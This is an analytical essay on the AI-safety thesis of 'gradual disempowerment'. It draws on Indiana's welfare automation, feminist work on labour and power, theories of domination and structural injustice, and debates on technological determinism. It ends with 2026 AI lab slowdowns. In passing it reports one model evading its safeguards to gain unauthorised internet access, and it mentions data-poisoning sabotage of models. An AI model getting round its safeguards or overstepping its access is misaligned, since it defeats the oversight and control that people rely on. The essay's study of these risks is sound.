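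An AI safety researcher could fairly say that people in Indiana corrected the system while they still ran the institutions around it. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that AI would also draft the bill, advise the governor and sort the complaints. The Indiana case isn't evidence either way about what would happen then, but it counts against the idea that automating one important service is enough to start an irreversible process.

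A structural critic would point out that the hybrid system kept the call centre and added more personal contact, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Long-running IBM suit against state back before COA*. Medicaid recipients who sued IBM and its partners complained that the state was still using the same subcontractors, as Courthouse News' *Class Sues IBM Over Medicaid Disaster* reports. Even this partial retreat cost the state an extra $125 million, according to the courts. One judge dissented because he thought the state had bought something better than its original contract promised.

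In a separate case, summarised in Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the state supreme court gave applicants some protection. It held in 2012 that the state's refusal notices were unconstitutional because they did not give the specific reason for refusal. The state also had to make reasonable allowances for Sheila Perdue's disability. But it did not have to give her a caseworker, and it could keep refusing food stamps to people who failed to cooperate. The ruling made refusals easier to contest but left the state free to decide how much help applicants got from a person.

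The reversal also came too late for some of the people it could have helped. Eubanks told a reporter about Omega Young, who had appealed the loss of her benefits (WCLK, 2018). Young died on 1 March 2009. She won her appeal the next day, and the state restored all her benefits.

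## Does being needed protect people from domination?

Indiana's government had little to lose by turning away people who were too ill to work. That fits the premise of Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People whose work was indispensable are a harder test of that premise, and feminist scholars have collected a great deal of evidence that such work often gave them no power.

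### Indispensable and powerless

Somebody has to bear children, feed them and nurse the sick, or a society would die out within a lifetime. Women have done most of this work for centuries, usually without pay. It did not bring them the vote or equal property rights, and in England a wife's wages legally belonged to her husband until 1870.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Class and Work*, Friedrich Engels thought women lost power when men came to control private property and the surplus it produced. The family became patriarchal, and the man at its head owned the women and often slaves as well. Capitalism then moved production out of the home and left wives dependent on their husbands' wages, although it also gave women a chance to earn their own.

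Some Marxist feminists of the 1970s argued that housewives in effect work for capitalists, because housework produces surplus value. Hartmann (1979) objected that these analyses treated women's relation to men as just part of workers' relation to capital. Her objection matters here because, even if every factory owner depended on housewives to feed the workforce, none had to bargain with them. A wife had to bargain with her husband, and the factory owners' need for her work gave her little help with that.

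Slavery is the clearest case of people being needed and still dominated. Cotton planters in the American South could not have run their estates without enslaved workers, and they used patrols, passes and fugitive slave laws to stop those workers from leaving. The more a planter depended on them, the more he stood to lose if they escaped, so his need gave him a reason to use force.

So being needed is not enough to protect people. It may still have helped these people, who might have fared even worse if nobody had wanted their labour. We can't tell from such cases alone, because they don't include a comparison with similar people whom nobody needed.

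### When does work bring power?

In *A General Theory of Gender Stratification*, the sociologist Rae Lesser Blumberg (1984) proposed that inequality between the sexes depends mainly on each sex's economic power. She defined this as relative control over the means of production and over what happens to the surplus. Biology and ideology play smaller parts in her theory.

On her account, doing essential work brings power only when the workers are hard to replace and control what they produce. Easily replaced workers gain little by threatening to stop work, and workers who don't control the product have nothing to trade or withhold. Women's economic power can also rise at one level of society while it falls at another. For example, a woman might decide how her family spends its money but have no say in how the state spends its taxes.

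This accounts for the cases fairly well. The English cotton spinners kept their jobs because mill owners could not easily replace them as supervisors. A housewife was hard to replace too, but where the law gave the family's property to her husband, she controlled little of what her work made possible. Enslaved workers controlled nothing they grew, and a planter with money could replace any one of them by buying someone else.

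The theory's weak point is its second condition, control over the product. Such control is already a form of power, so the explanation risks being circular. Blumberg's explanation is most informative where we can observe control separately from the power it is meant to explain, for instance in the rules about who inherits land or who may sell the harvest.

If Blumberg is right, AI threatens the first condition directly by making people easier to replace. People who never met the second condition would have less bargaining power to lose. This is an inference from her theory, and applying the studies of farming and oil below to AI is also an inference. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites neither Blumberg nor those studies, although it uses general research on oil states.

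### A bargaining example

A simple calculation shows how replaceability and control interact. The figures are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose an owner and a worker can produce 100 together, while alone the owner can make 40 and the worker 10. Cooperating gives them a surplus of 50 over what they would make separately. If they split the surplus equally, the worker gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the owner gets 40 + 25 = 65.

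The owner then buys a machine and can make 85 alone, while their joint output stays at 100. The surplus shrinks to 5, and the worker gets 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. The worker is as skilled and hard-working as before, but has lost almost two-thirds of the income because the owner would now lose little by walking away. If the owner can make *s* alone and the worker can make *w*, the worker's share is (100 − *s* + *w*) / 2, so each extra unit the owner can make alone reduces the worker's share by half a unit.

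If the worker is not free to leave and gets only bare subsistence, say 5, the owner keeps 95. A machine that lets the owner make 85 alone doesn't change this split in the same way, because the owner was never paying for the worker's agreement and still keeps more with the worker than without.

Real workers bargain in groups, and custom and law affect the split, so these numbers are a poor guide to actual wages. But they do show how one machine could affect a free worker quite differently from a captive one, because the free worker has a bargaining position to lose.

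### What the plough did to women's position

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, studied the plough, a much older machine. The economist Ester Boserup had suggested in 1970 that it pushed women out of farming. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes grip and upper-body strength, which gave men an advantage they did not have with a hoe. Ploughed land also needs less weeding, a job that women and children usually did. Driving an ox while looking after a small child is also dangerous. On this account, men therefore took over the fields, women worked mostly at home, and people came to believe that women belonged there.

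To test this, Alesina and colleagues used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they were before industrialisation. Women did a smaller share of the farm work in groups that used the plough, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale from "males only" to "females only". The researchers then matched the groups to 7,612 present-day languages and a map of the world's population to estimate what share of each country's people had ancestors who ploughed.

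In 2000, women's participation in the labour force was lower in countries with more plough ancestry, after adjustment for income, climate, suitability for farming and several other differences. Where plough ancestry was one standard deviation (about 47 percentage points) higher, participation was 5.85 percentage points lower. The share of firms with a female owner was 7.19 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament was 2.28 points lower.

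Societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues also compared places by which crops their land suited. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and a place's suitability for either group is unlikely to depend on what its inhabitants think about women. Estimates based on this difference agreed with the others. Part of the effect also seems to work through beliefs. Among immigrants' children who had grown up in the United States or Europe, those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal views about the sexes, and the women among them were less likely to work.

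The study gives the safety argument some support. When a new tool made women's labour less important in the main industry of the time, women's position worsened, and the loss outlasted the work that caused it. But the result for women's share of seats in parliament, the most direct measure of power, is the least secure, because it is statistically significant only after adjusting for a country's present income. Without that adjustment, income partly offsets the plough's negative effect, since countries with a history of plough use tend to be richer and richer countries tend to elect more women.

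Alesina and colleagues also define equality narrowly, as equality in work outside the home, and don't claim that women were better or worse off under the plough. Their study can't explain differences within western Europe, where nearly everybody's ancestors ploughed.

Women were also still needed in societies that used the plough. They did about the same share of the cooking and water-fetching as in societies without it, but they lost a role in growing the main crops. A society could depend on their other work without giving them control over the harvest. On Blumberg's theory, losing that role in farming would matter even if their work at home was just as essential.

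The persistence of beliefs could also slow the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If ideas about women outlasted the plough, the idea that every citizen deserves a vote might outlast the state's need for citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, which could make such ideas disappear much sooner. The study of the plough can't tell us whether they would last, because it concerns beliefs that parents passed on to their children.

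### Oil and women's political influence

A government funded by oil needs its citizens less, which is why oil states appear in the argument about AI. In *Oil, Islam, and Women*, Ross (2008) examined how oil affects women in particular.

He began with a known effect of oil booms. Selling oil abroad raises the value of a country's currency, so imports become cheaper and factories that make goods such as clothing struggle to compete. Those factories employ many women. Construction and retail grow instead, but in several countries employers there hire only men. Meanwhile, husbands earn more and the government hands out more money, so fewer wives look for a job.

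Ross gave three reasons why women would then lose political influence. Women who work outside the home form political views of their own. They meet one another, which makes it easier to organise. And their importance to the economy forces the government to take their interests into account. Kulveit and colleagues' premise depends on the third reason, while the first two would apply even if the government did not need these women.

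In Ross's data on 169 countries from 1960 to 2002, the female share of a country's workforce tended to fall the year after its oil income rose. Across countries, an extra $1,280 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) was associated with a share of parliamentary seats held by women that was 2.15 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 3.43). In the Middle East, women held 3.0 per cent of parliamentary seats in oil-rich countries and 9.2 per cent in the rest.

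Ross's figures suggest that women's employment explains only part of the link between oil and women's seats. When he added employment to the calculation, the link became about 30 per cent weaker. He warned that the statistics provided little evidence about causes, and they can't distinguish between the three reasons he gave.

Ross used South Korea to show how work could lead to influence. The country built up its export industries from the 1960s, and women took many of the factory jobs for less than half of men's wages. By 1975, industries with mostly female workforces earned 70 per cent of the country's export income. Women began to organise for better conditions and equal treatment in the 1970s, and in 1987, as the country became more democratic, activists founded a national association that openly confronted the government. Several laws on women's rights followed. The number of women in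 the national assembly rose from 8 in the 1992–96 term to 16 in 2000–04.

Kulveit and colleagues also say that in South Korea, investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy after two generations. But the women in the factories were already essential to the economy in 1975, when they had very low pay and little political power. This probably gave them leverage, but they had to organise and wait for a political opening before they could use much of it.

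### The replies to Ross

Groh and Rothschild questioned whether oil was responsible, arguing that the "deep cultural history" of the Arabian Peninsula better explained the correlation between oil and women's employment. Ross (2012), in *What's So Special about the Arabian Peninsula?*, replied that they had not explained what, other than oil, would make the peninsula so different from its neighbours. His original employment results had also held when he left out the two most influential countries.

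Pippa Norris, and separately Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel, used opinion surveys and found that attitudes to gender equality were associated with Islam rather than oil. Good Authority's *Oil, Islam, and Women Revisited*, a blog post by a political scientist working with Ross on another project, called the dispute hard to settle. The surveys covered fewer countries than the employment data. They also measured opinions, so oil could still affect who has a job even if it doesn't affect what people believe.

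Mavisakalyan and Tarverdi, in *Oil and Women*, tested cause and effect more directly. A country's politics can influence how much oil it pumps, so they used differences in natural oil endowments to isolate the effect of production. They confirmed that oil reduced women's employment and political representation, and found that women also married earlier and had more children.

Two of Mavisakalyan and Tarverdi's other findings are less favourable to the argument. Oil moved women out of industry but increased their employment in services, so some of them found other work. When oil wealth was measured as a share of GDP instead of per person, its link with women's employment was no longer statistically significant. They consider the share a more biased measure because it also depends on how well the rest of the economy is doing. Even so, a theory about states that depend on oil instead of people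 should probably hold when the measure is how much a country depends on oil.

It seems fairly likely that women have lost some jobs and political influence because of large oil incomes, at least where employers keep them out of other work. Ross noted that the oil booms of the 1970s reduced women's employment in countries that strictly divided men's and women's jobs, such as Algeria and Nigeria, but not in Norway, Mexico or Malaysia. The availability of other work matters for a comparison with AI because Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which displaced workers have no other jobs to go to.

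The measured effect is also small, about two seats in a parliament of a hundred. Like the study of the plough, Ross's research is about one group falling behind another. Men in oil states still had work, often at better wages. Neither study can show what happens when an economy no longer needs the work of either sex.

### A floor under cruelty

Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply to the examples of wives and slaves. They set aside whether societies are just and point out that even the worst systems of the past relied on people. This gave people some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this view, being needed limits how badly people can be treated, and AI could remove that limit.

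The bargaining example shows how that might happen. The owner keeps feeding the captive worker because doing so leaves the owner with 95, compared with 85 alone. If a better machine allowed the owner to make 96 alone, the owner would have less by keeping the worker. The captive worker's income would therefore stay the same for years as the machine improved, then disappear. A free worker would lose income steadily until the machine could make 90, at which point the owner would gain nothing by keeping the worker on. The free worker could still make 10 alone, but only if nobody had taken the land or tools needed to do it.

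Historically, being needed seems to have protected populations better than individuals. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births for generations. Planters needed a workforce, but they could replace the people who died by buying more captives. Minorities have not been able to rely on being needed either. Nazi Germany murdered millions of Jews while it was short of labour. A regime needs the support of enough soldiers, officials and workers, but this group may exclude many of the people it rules.

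The reply also supports less than Kulveit and colleagues sometimes claim. They argue that states extended schooling and political rights because they needed their people, which would mean that being needed gets people treated well, not just kept alive. But a government can also use schools to make the people it needs more obedient. "Education or indoctrination?" is how the title begins on one study they cite on this point, about the origins of public school systems.

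The existential part of the gradual disempowerment argument requires only that everyone would be in danger if no institution depended on people. That could be true even if dependence on women's work brought women little freedom. The feminist evidence is more damaging to the idea that today's institutions treat people well because they need them. It also changes who we should expect to lose bargaining power first. A well-paid engineer who can resign has a lot of bargaining power to lose when a machine can do the same work. An unpaid carer with no income of her own has much less, though she too would be at risk if her family or the state no longer had a reason to support her.

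## Can people be dominated when nobody dominates them?

The word "domination" comes from the Latin *dominus*, "master". The captive worker in the bargaining example has an owner, who benefits from the arrangement and could end it. If gradual disempowerment ran its full course, there might be no human in the owner's place. People would have lost control over their lives, but it is not obvious that anyone would be dominating them.

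If domination requires someone who dominates, structural critics and AI safety researchers are describing different things, at least once the process of disempowerment no longer benefits any human. But if people can be dominated without anyone dominating them, the critics may already have a theory of what the safety researchers fear.

### One agent's power over another

The most influential modern theory of domination comes from political philosophers called republicans (unrelated to the American party), who hold that a person is free when nobody dominates them. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, says that one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere arbitrarily in some of the second's choices, even if they never do. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, gives the example of a benevolent dictator, who treats people well today but offers them no guarantee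 about tomorrow.

Pettit and Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, think that only an agent, something that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires, can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes Lovett as saying that "to be dominated is to have a master". Storms and diseases can ruin people's lives, but they don't dominate anyone except metaphorically. On this view, people who lost their influence through a process that no one directed would have suffered a misfortune rather than domination. They might be vulnerable to domination later, if somebody took advantage of their weakness.

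A company or a state can be an agent too, because its members have arranged to act together. Loose collections of people are harder to classify. The students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor if they all chose to, but that doesn't mean they dominate the professor. Lovett argues that a group can dominate only if its members have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together. Diners in an expensive restaurant meet this condition when a homeless man comes in to use the toilet, because each can count on the others and the staff to support throwing him out.

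On Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies racing to automate can't coordinate. Lovett could therefore say that each company dominates its own employees, but not that the companies together dominate humanity.

The republican theory has trouble with people who have no master yet but can't avoid getting one. Nineteenth-century American labour campaigners pointed out that workers who owned no land or tools could not produce anything without first finding a boss. No particular employer had power over a worker still looking for a job, yet the worker was already unfree. Republicans usually reply that social structures make domination possible, while people do the dominating. This reply is reasonable for someone who will soon have a boss, but it doesn't cover someone whom no employer will ever need.

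### Injustice without an oppressor

In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014, reprinted from a 1990 chapter), Young used "oppression" for the disadvantages that some groups suffer through the everyday practices of a well-intentioned society. Oppression in this sense doesn't require anyone to dominate those groups. The people who sustain it are mostly just doing their jobs, so replacing the rulers or passing a few laws won't end it.

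Young calls people powerless when they take orders, rarely have the right to give them, and do work that leaves little room for skill or judgement. She had in mind workers outside the professions, but the Dutch grants officials were also becoming powerless in this sense as their office computerised.

Young defined marginalised people as those whom "the system of labor cannot or will not use". She thought marginalisation was perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression, because it can expose a whole category of people to severe poverty and even extermination. She argued that it is unjust even when people have food and shelter, because they still suffer from uselessness, boredom and a lack of self-respect. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

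Young later used the example of Sandy, a single mother of two who is close to homelessness although neither she nor anybody else is at fault. Sandy's landlord decides to sell the building, so she has to move. Young allowed that some people in a housing market lie or break the law. But many try to be decent while pursuing their own interests, and the combined result still puts people like Sandy at risk. The political theorist Maeve McKeown discusses the case in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024).

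So Young's theory doesn't need a culprit. But she thought that every oppressed group has a counterpart that is privileged in relation to it, and that some people benefit significantly from the housing market that threatens Sandy. *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality* (Hominh, 2024) notes that theories without an oppressing group still include a group that benefits.

Hominh prefers a model with many ranks, based on B. R. Ambedkar's analysis of caste in India. People in the middle ranks may defend a hierarchy that harms them overall because they are above somebody. This could help explain why managers would support automation that slowly reduces their own authority, as long as their staff lose authority faster. But a hierarchy still has a top, and gradual disempowerment might end with no human at the top.

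### Power that rests on laws and norms

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) takes a position between the republicans and the structural theorists. Gädeke imagines a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke thinks the case creates a problem for his view. If the mere ability to interfere is enough, the mugger dominates everybody he has noticed and could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him. If the mugger dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination means actual interference, and the benevolent dictator would no longer count as dominating anyone.

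Gädeke answers that domination depends on laws and social norms that give some people lasting power over others. A slave might be stronger and cleverer than the slaveholder, but the law lets the slaveholder force the slave to work. Informal norms can have the same effect. She imagines a society that treats a woman's "no" as part of flirting. Many men there may never force themselves on anyone, but any of them could, and people would think there was something wrong with a woman who complained. A mugger with no such support is violent, but on this account he doesn't dominate his victim.

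Gädeke also recognises systemic domination, which people suffer beyond their relation to any particular dominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view with the example of a woman who might avoid every man who could control her and still live in a society that decides what she must do without giving her a voice. Feminist republicans such as Jennifer Einspahr have also treated patriarchy itself as a structure of domination.

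This theory seems to fit gradual disempowerment better than a sudden AI takeover. An AI system that seized power by hacking into weapons would at first resemble the mugger. One that acquired legal authority over benefits, property and policing, one sensible step at a time, would have the standing power that Gädeke calls domination, if it could be an agent at all.

But Gädeke's theory also seems to imply that a kidnapper who holds someone in a cellar for years doesn't dominate them, since no law or norm supports him, and that is hard to believe. It is unclear what she would say about structures that disempowered everybody, because the ones she describes empower some people while disempowering others.

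### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

McKeown thinks theories of structural injustice have paid too little attention to powerful people. She distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is pure when nobody intends it, could foresee it or could remedy it. It is avoidable when people could foresee it and some of them could remedy it but fail to. It is deliberate when powerful agents keep it going because they benefit from it.

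McKeown classes the housing shortage that threatens Sandy as avoidable. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have lawyers and 90 per cent of tenants don't, and a legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. Sweatshops are her example of deliberate injustice, because multinational clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap. She doubts that any pure cases exist. Climate change is a possible example, but governments and companies could do much more about it.

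*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies McKeown's avoidable category to the competition for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. Researchers have good reason to chase high scores, which bring prestige, citations and trust, but the combined effect favours wealthy laboratories and pushes aside other work, such as research on less widely used languages. Branford and Kraft hold the leading laboratories more responsible than others because those laboratories have more power to change this. Their argument is mainly conceptual, so it shows how the category could apply to AI but not how much harm the competition does.

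The same categories can be applied to the adoption of AI. Suppose a medium-sized insurer replaces its claims staff with AI because its rivals have done so. It can't remedy the wider loss of human influence, and might go out of business if it tried. But McKeown's test covers everyone involved, and a government could set rules for all insurers at once. The outcome is also foreseeable, if only because Kulveit and colleagues have published a warning about it. The injustice is therefore avoidable rather than pure. It would come closer to being pure if international competition prevented governments from acting too.

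A leading AI laboratory that could slow down and doesn't is hard to classify, because McKeown asks whether an agent could remedy the injustice, and a laboratory that slowed down alone might only let a rival take the lead. If it was far ahead, or could persuade the others to slow down too, the injustice would be avoidable. If it also lobbied against rules that would bind every laboratory, to protect its profits, it would behave more like the clothing companies.

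The clearest case of deliberate injustice is a government that installs AI because it wants officials who cannot refuse orders. McKeown borrows the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's idea that one person's power over another depends on third parties. Grades, for example, give a teacher power only because parents, universities and employers take them seriously. A ruler likewise depends on officials, who might refuse to cooperate, and AI could replace them. Pettit and Lovett would also call this domination, because the government is an agent that has freed itself from a check. But a government that only wanted to stop officials from taking bribes might end up with the same unchecked power, and the injustice would then be avoidable rather than deliberate.

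Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, suggests that an injustice might count as structural only when nobody can trace it to a particular agent's fault. By that definition, the government's conduct would be ordinary wrongdoing, and only the insurer's case would clearly still be structural.

McKeown's three categories also leave out injustices that people foresaw but can no longer remedy. Gradual disempowerment would eventually become one if the people who could stop it gradually lost the ability to do so. It would no longer be avoidable, but it still wouldn't be pure, because people had foreseen it.

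### Could an AI system dominate people?

Some companies have replaced warehouse supervisors with algorithms that assign work, cut the paid hours of workers who are too slow, and dismiss them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this as a possible case of mastery without a human master, since the workers typically have no way to contest the decisions. A republican could reply that the company has power over the workers because it chose the algorithm and can switch it off, even if its managers never look at what it does.

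Maas makes a similar argument about AI in fields such as health care. Developers, and the organisations that use their systems, dominate the people affected because they make the important decisions and existing social structures favour them. The systems are also often too opaque for anyone to hold either group to account. Even companies that consult the public resemble the benevolent dictator if they can ignore the answers. The argument is persuasive as long as the companies control their systems, but if they lost control, nobody would be in the dictator's position, except perhaps the AI.

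Republican theorists would have to decide whether that AI was an agent. Lovett would count it as one if it could act intentionally on beliefs and desires, and Pettit adds that a dominator must be aware of its power over the other party. An AI system that met both conditions could dominate people even if it treated them well. If no AI system met them, a world run by AI might contain no domination, no matter how little say people had.

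This result is awkward because people might be equally unable to contest decisions in both worlds. A republican can answer that being at the mercy of another's will is a distinct wrong, just as murder differs from death in a landslide. That is a good reason to reserve the word "domination" for what agents do, but it doesn't make the loss of control less serious.

Gädeke would face the same question about any particular AI system's power over a person, but it matters less for Young. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, applies Young's distinction between oppression and domination to systems that make decisions from data. For Young, oppression prevents people from developing their abilities, while domination prevents them from helping to set the rules they live under. An AI system without beliefs or desires could contribute to domination in this sense if institutions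 relied on it and shut people out of their decisions.

### When no human gains

McKeown also adopts Wartenberg's view that domination lasts because dominators keep benefiting from the people they dominate, as landlords benefit from tenants' rent. If AI did all the work, employers would have nothing to gain from workers and would lose this reason to dominate them. On Wartenberg's account, then, gradual disempowerment could end the domination of workers and still leave them worse off.

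Other structural theories can cover a process with no human beneficiary, because they don't define the problem by who gains. One is Marx's account of the market, as the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads it. Producers must make whatever is most profitable, regardless of what they think is worth making, or lose their business to competitors who will. Owners face this pressure as well as workers, so Roberts's account is the closest match to the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

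The theory risks finding domination everywhere. A baker who has to match the price of bread across the street is under pressure, but few people would say the market dominates her, particularly if she could close the shop and do something else. The theory is more convincing when nobody can leave the market or change its rules, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear will happen.

Young's idea of domination as exclusion from decisions also fits, and is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by disempowerment. But Young thought most people in advanced capitalist countries already had no regular part in the decisions that shape their lives. On her view, gradual disempowerment would worsen an existing condition for most people and be new mainly for the powerful.

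Kim's *Two Kinds of Structural Injustice* offers another way to describe a loss that benefits nobody. It separates unfreedom, in which social structures stop people from developing and using important abilities, from subordination, in which structures place one group below another. American men die by suicide about four times as often as women, and Kim attributes this partly to norms that discourage men from asking for help. Since men are not subordinate to women, this is unfreedom without subordination. Gradual disempowerment could be the same kind of unfreedom, but affecting everyone. Kim doesn't extend the idea to everyone, and connects men's unfreedom with their dominant position over women.

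Anyone who extends these theories to gradual disempowerment has to explain why the loss would be an injustice rather than bad luck. Jonathan Wolff, another contributor to Browne and McKeown's book, treats structural harm as a misfortune unless there is an identifiable reason to call it unjust. McKeown's avoidable category gives such a reason for the years in which governments or laboratories could still have prevented the loss. People living afterwards might have no master to overthrow but could still say earlier governments and companies had wronged them.

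## Can people stop the process, and by what means?

Governments and laboratories are to blame for a loss of human influence only if they could have prevented it. A strict technological determinist would say that they could not, because society can only adapt to technology. Few scholars accept that label, and most use it to criticise others.

Ellul and Winner were both accused of technological determinism. Jedlička cites Winner's *Autonomous Technology* for the view that technology develops more or less by itself and overpowers society. Yet Dotson (2015), a scholar of science and technology studies, credits the same book with the first analysis of determinism's political implications. Dotson is interested in how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. This belief can do harm even if it is false, because people who think they have no choice will not look for alternatives.

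### What the gradual scenarios leave out

In August 2026, Jedlička accused Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, of determinism, mainly because of how their scenarios treat feedback. Some changes reinforce themselves, as when companies spend the profits of automation on lobbying for more automation. Others provoke a reaction that reduces them, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns off the heating. Jedlička argues that both scenarios contain only the self-reinforcing kind, so society slides towards catastrophe with little resistance.

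He thinks they neglect how people interpret events. A sound bank can fail because depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. People's response to AI will likewise depend on what they think it is doing. Workers who blame AI for their dismissal may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.

Jedlička expects people to organise on both sides. Staff of AI companies and their suppliers would have livelihoods to protect, and could form a bloc he calls "AI-loyalists". People who had lost their jobs or independence might form a movement against them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already held hunger strikes and tried to sabotage models by planting bad training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled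 professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the Luddites did.

Jedlička also expects early decisions to cause lock-in. Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846. The North's victory in the Civil War helped spread the same width across the United States, which had used more than twenty different widths. Jedlička thinks that choices about training data, or about whether to publish a model for anyone to use, could have similarly lasting effects on AI.

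Countries will make these choices differently. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. But a state strong enough to restrain AI companies may also be strong enough to dominate its citizens, so these differences are only partly reassuring.

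The psychological mechanisms he describes could lead people either to defend AI or to resist it. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots in their homes and treated them as a source of security while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may defend them. But people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to get it back, so an AI that watches or directs them could provoke a rebellion.

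The critique is most persuasive about conflict, because *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions protest and revolution mainly to suggest that AI-run surveillance could prevent them. It is less fair about feedback, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether one part of society might correct another, and argue that the correction can backfire. For example, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they think. If it gives voters more power instead, it becomes more exposed to whatever AI has led them to believe.

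A history of resistance also doesn't show that resistance works. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the machines stayed.

### The social singularity

Futurists use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve so quickly that it transforms the world. Jedlička proposes that a "social singularity" could come first, in which people cause a break in the way society works because they expect the technological one. Their response would have to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so a protest or a regulatory delay would not qualify. If a country nationalised its AI companies because voters expected superhuman AI within five years, the expectation would have changed events whether or not it was correct.

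A prediction can defeat itself in this way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses "AI could wipe out the working class", a video lecture that US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Sanders presumably hopes that people will prove his warning wrong, even though the lecture's title sounds deterministic.

The idea is weak because so many outcomes would fit it. Jedlička accepts that the upheaval might halt advanced AI, that rulers might suppress it and emerge stronger, or that people might ignore the warnings until the technological singularity arrived anyway. He says that his framework is not a complete predictive model, and he leaves it to later research to determine the conditions under which each mechanism would prevail. He gives good reasons to doubt that events will follow a single smooth path,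 but little help in judging which path is likely.

### When competition removes the choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that whether determinists are right depends largely on scale. Someone who studies one newspaper over five years will see managers, unions and engineers choosing between keyboards. That is consistent with the pattern visible across the whole world over five centuries, in which nearly every society ended up with guns and railways.

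Dafoe attributed the larger pattern to economic and military competition. A society can choose a less powerful technology, but it then tends to become poorer or weaker than its rivals, until it copies them or falls under their control. People make every decision in this process, but the result looks as though technology dictated it. Kulveit and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that competition constrains the overall outcome even if everyone is free to make non-competitive choices for a while.

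Japan's history illustrates both points. Its rulers restricted firearms from the seventeenth century, when they faced no serious foreign threat. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired a modern army and navy within a few decades.

MacInnes and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to how states treat their people. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, they write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An apparently beneficial invention can therefore leave people worse off if it helps unequal states outcompete more equal ones. AI could do this by letting a government build a strong army without first educating its citizens.

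Historical evidence supports part of this. *Technological Change and the International System* found that, over two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few countries. It also found that governments' policies to promote technology were related to worries about international competition. The study measured the speed of adoption, so it doesn't show that rivalry made states treat people worse. Its results also give some reason for hope, because if the pressure rises and falls with rivalry, diplomacy might reduce it.

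The best reply to Jedlička's point about differences between countries is that competition limits how much they can differ. Parliament could decide how wide Britain's railway tracks would be, but a country that refused railways would have fallen behind. Likewise, Europe might be able to choose a gentler form of AI but not to give AI only a small role. How much freedom countries have depends on how big an advantage they would gain by delegating fully to AI, which nobody yet knows.

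### The slowdown of 2026

If competition were as strict as this, no leading AI company would slow down by itself. In 2026 two of them did.

A letter in July was titled "Pacing the Frontier". In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the industry to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down behind a safety car. He called the comparison imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

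On 30 November, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

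Later that day OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that one reason is OpenAI's view that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. OpenAI builds such systems, and its concern is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues.

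The pauses are evidence against the idea that no company can risk stopping even briefly. But they may not have set Anthropic back much. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

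Slowing down might even be profitable. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 per cent of it on serving paying customers. The rest went on training, research and free users, among other things. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and investors might welcome a period of lower spending.

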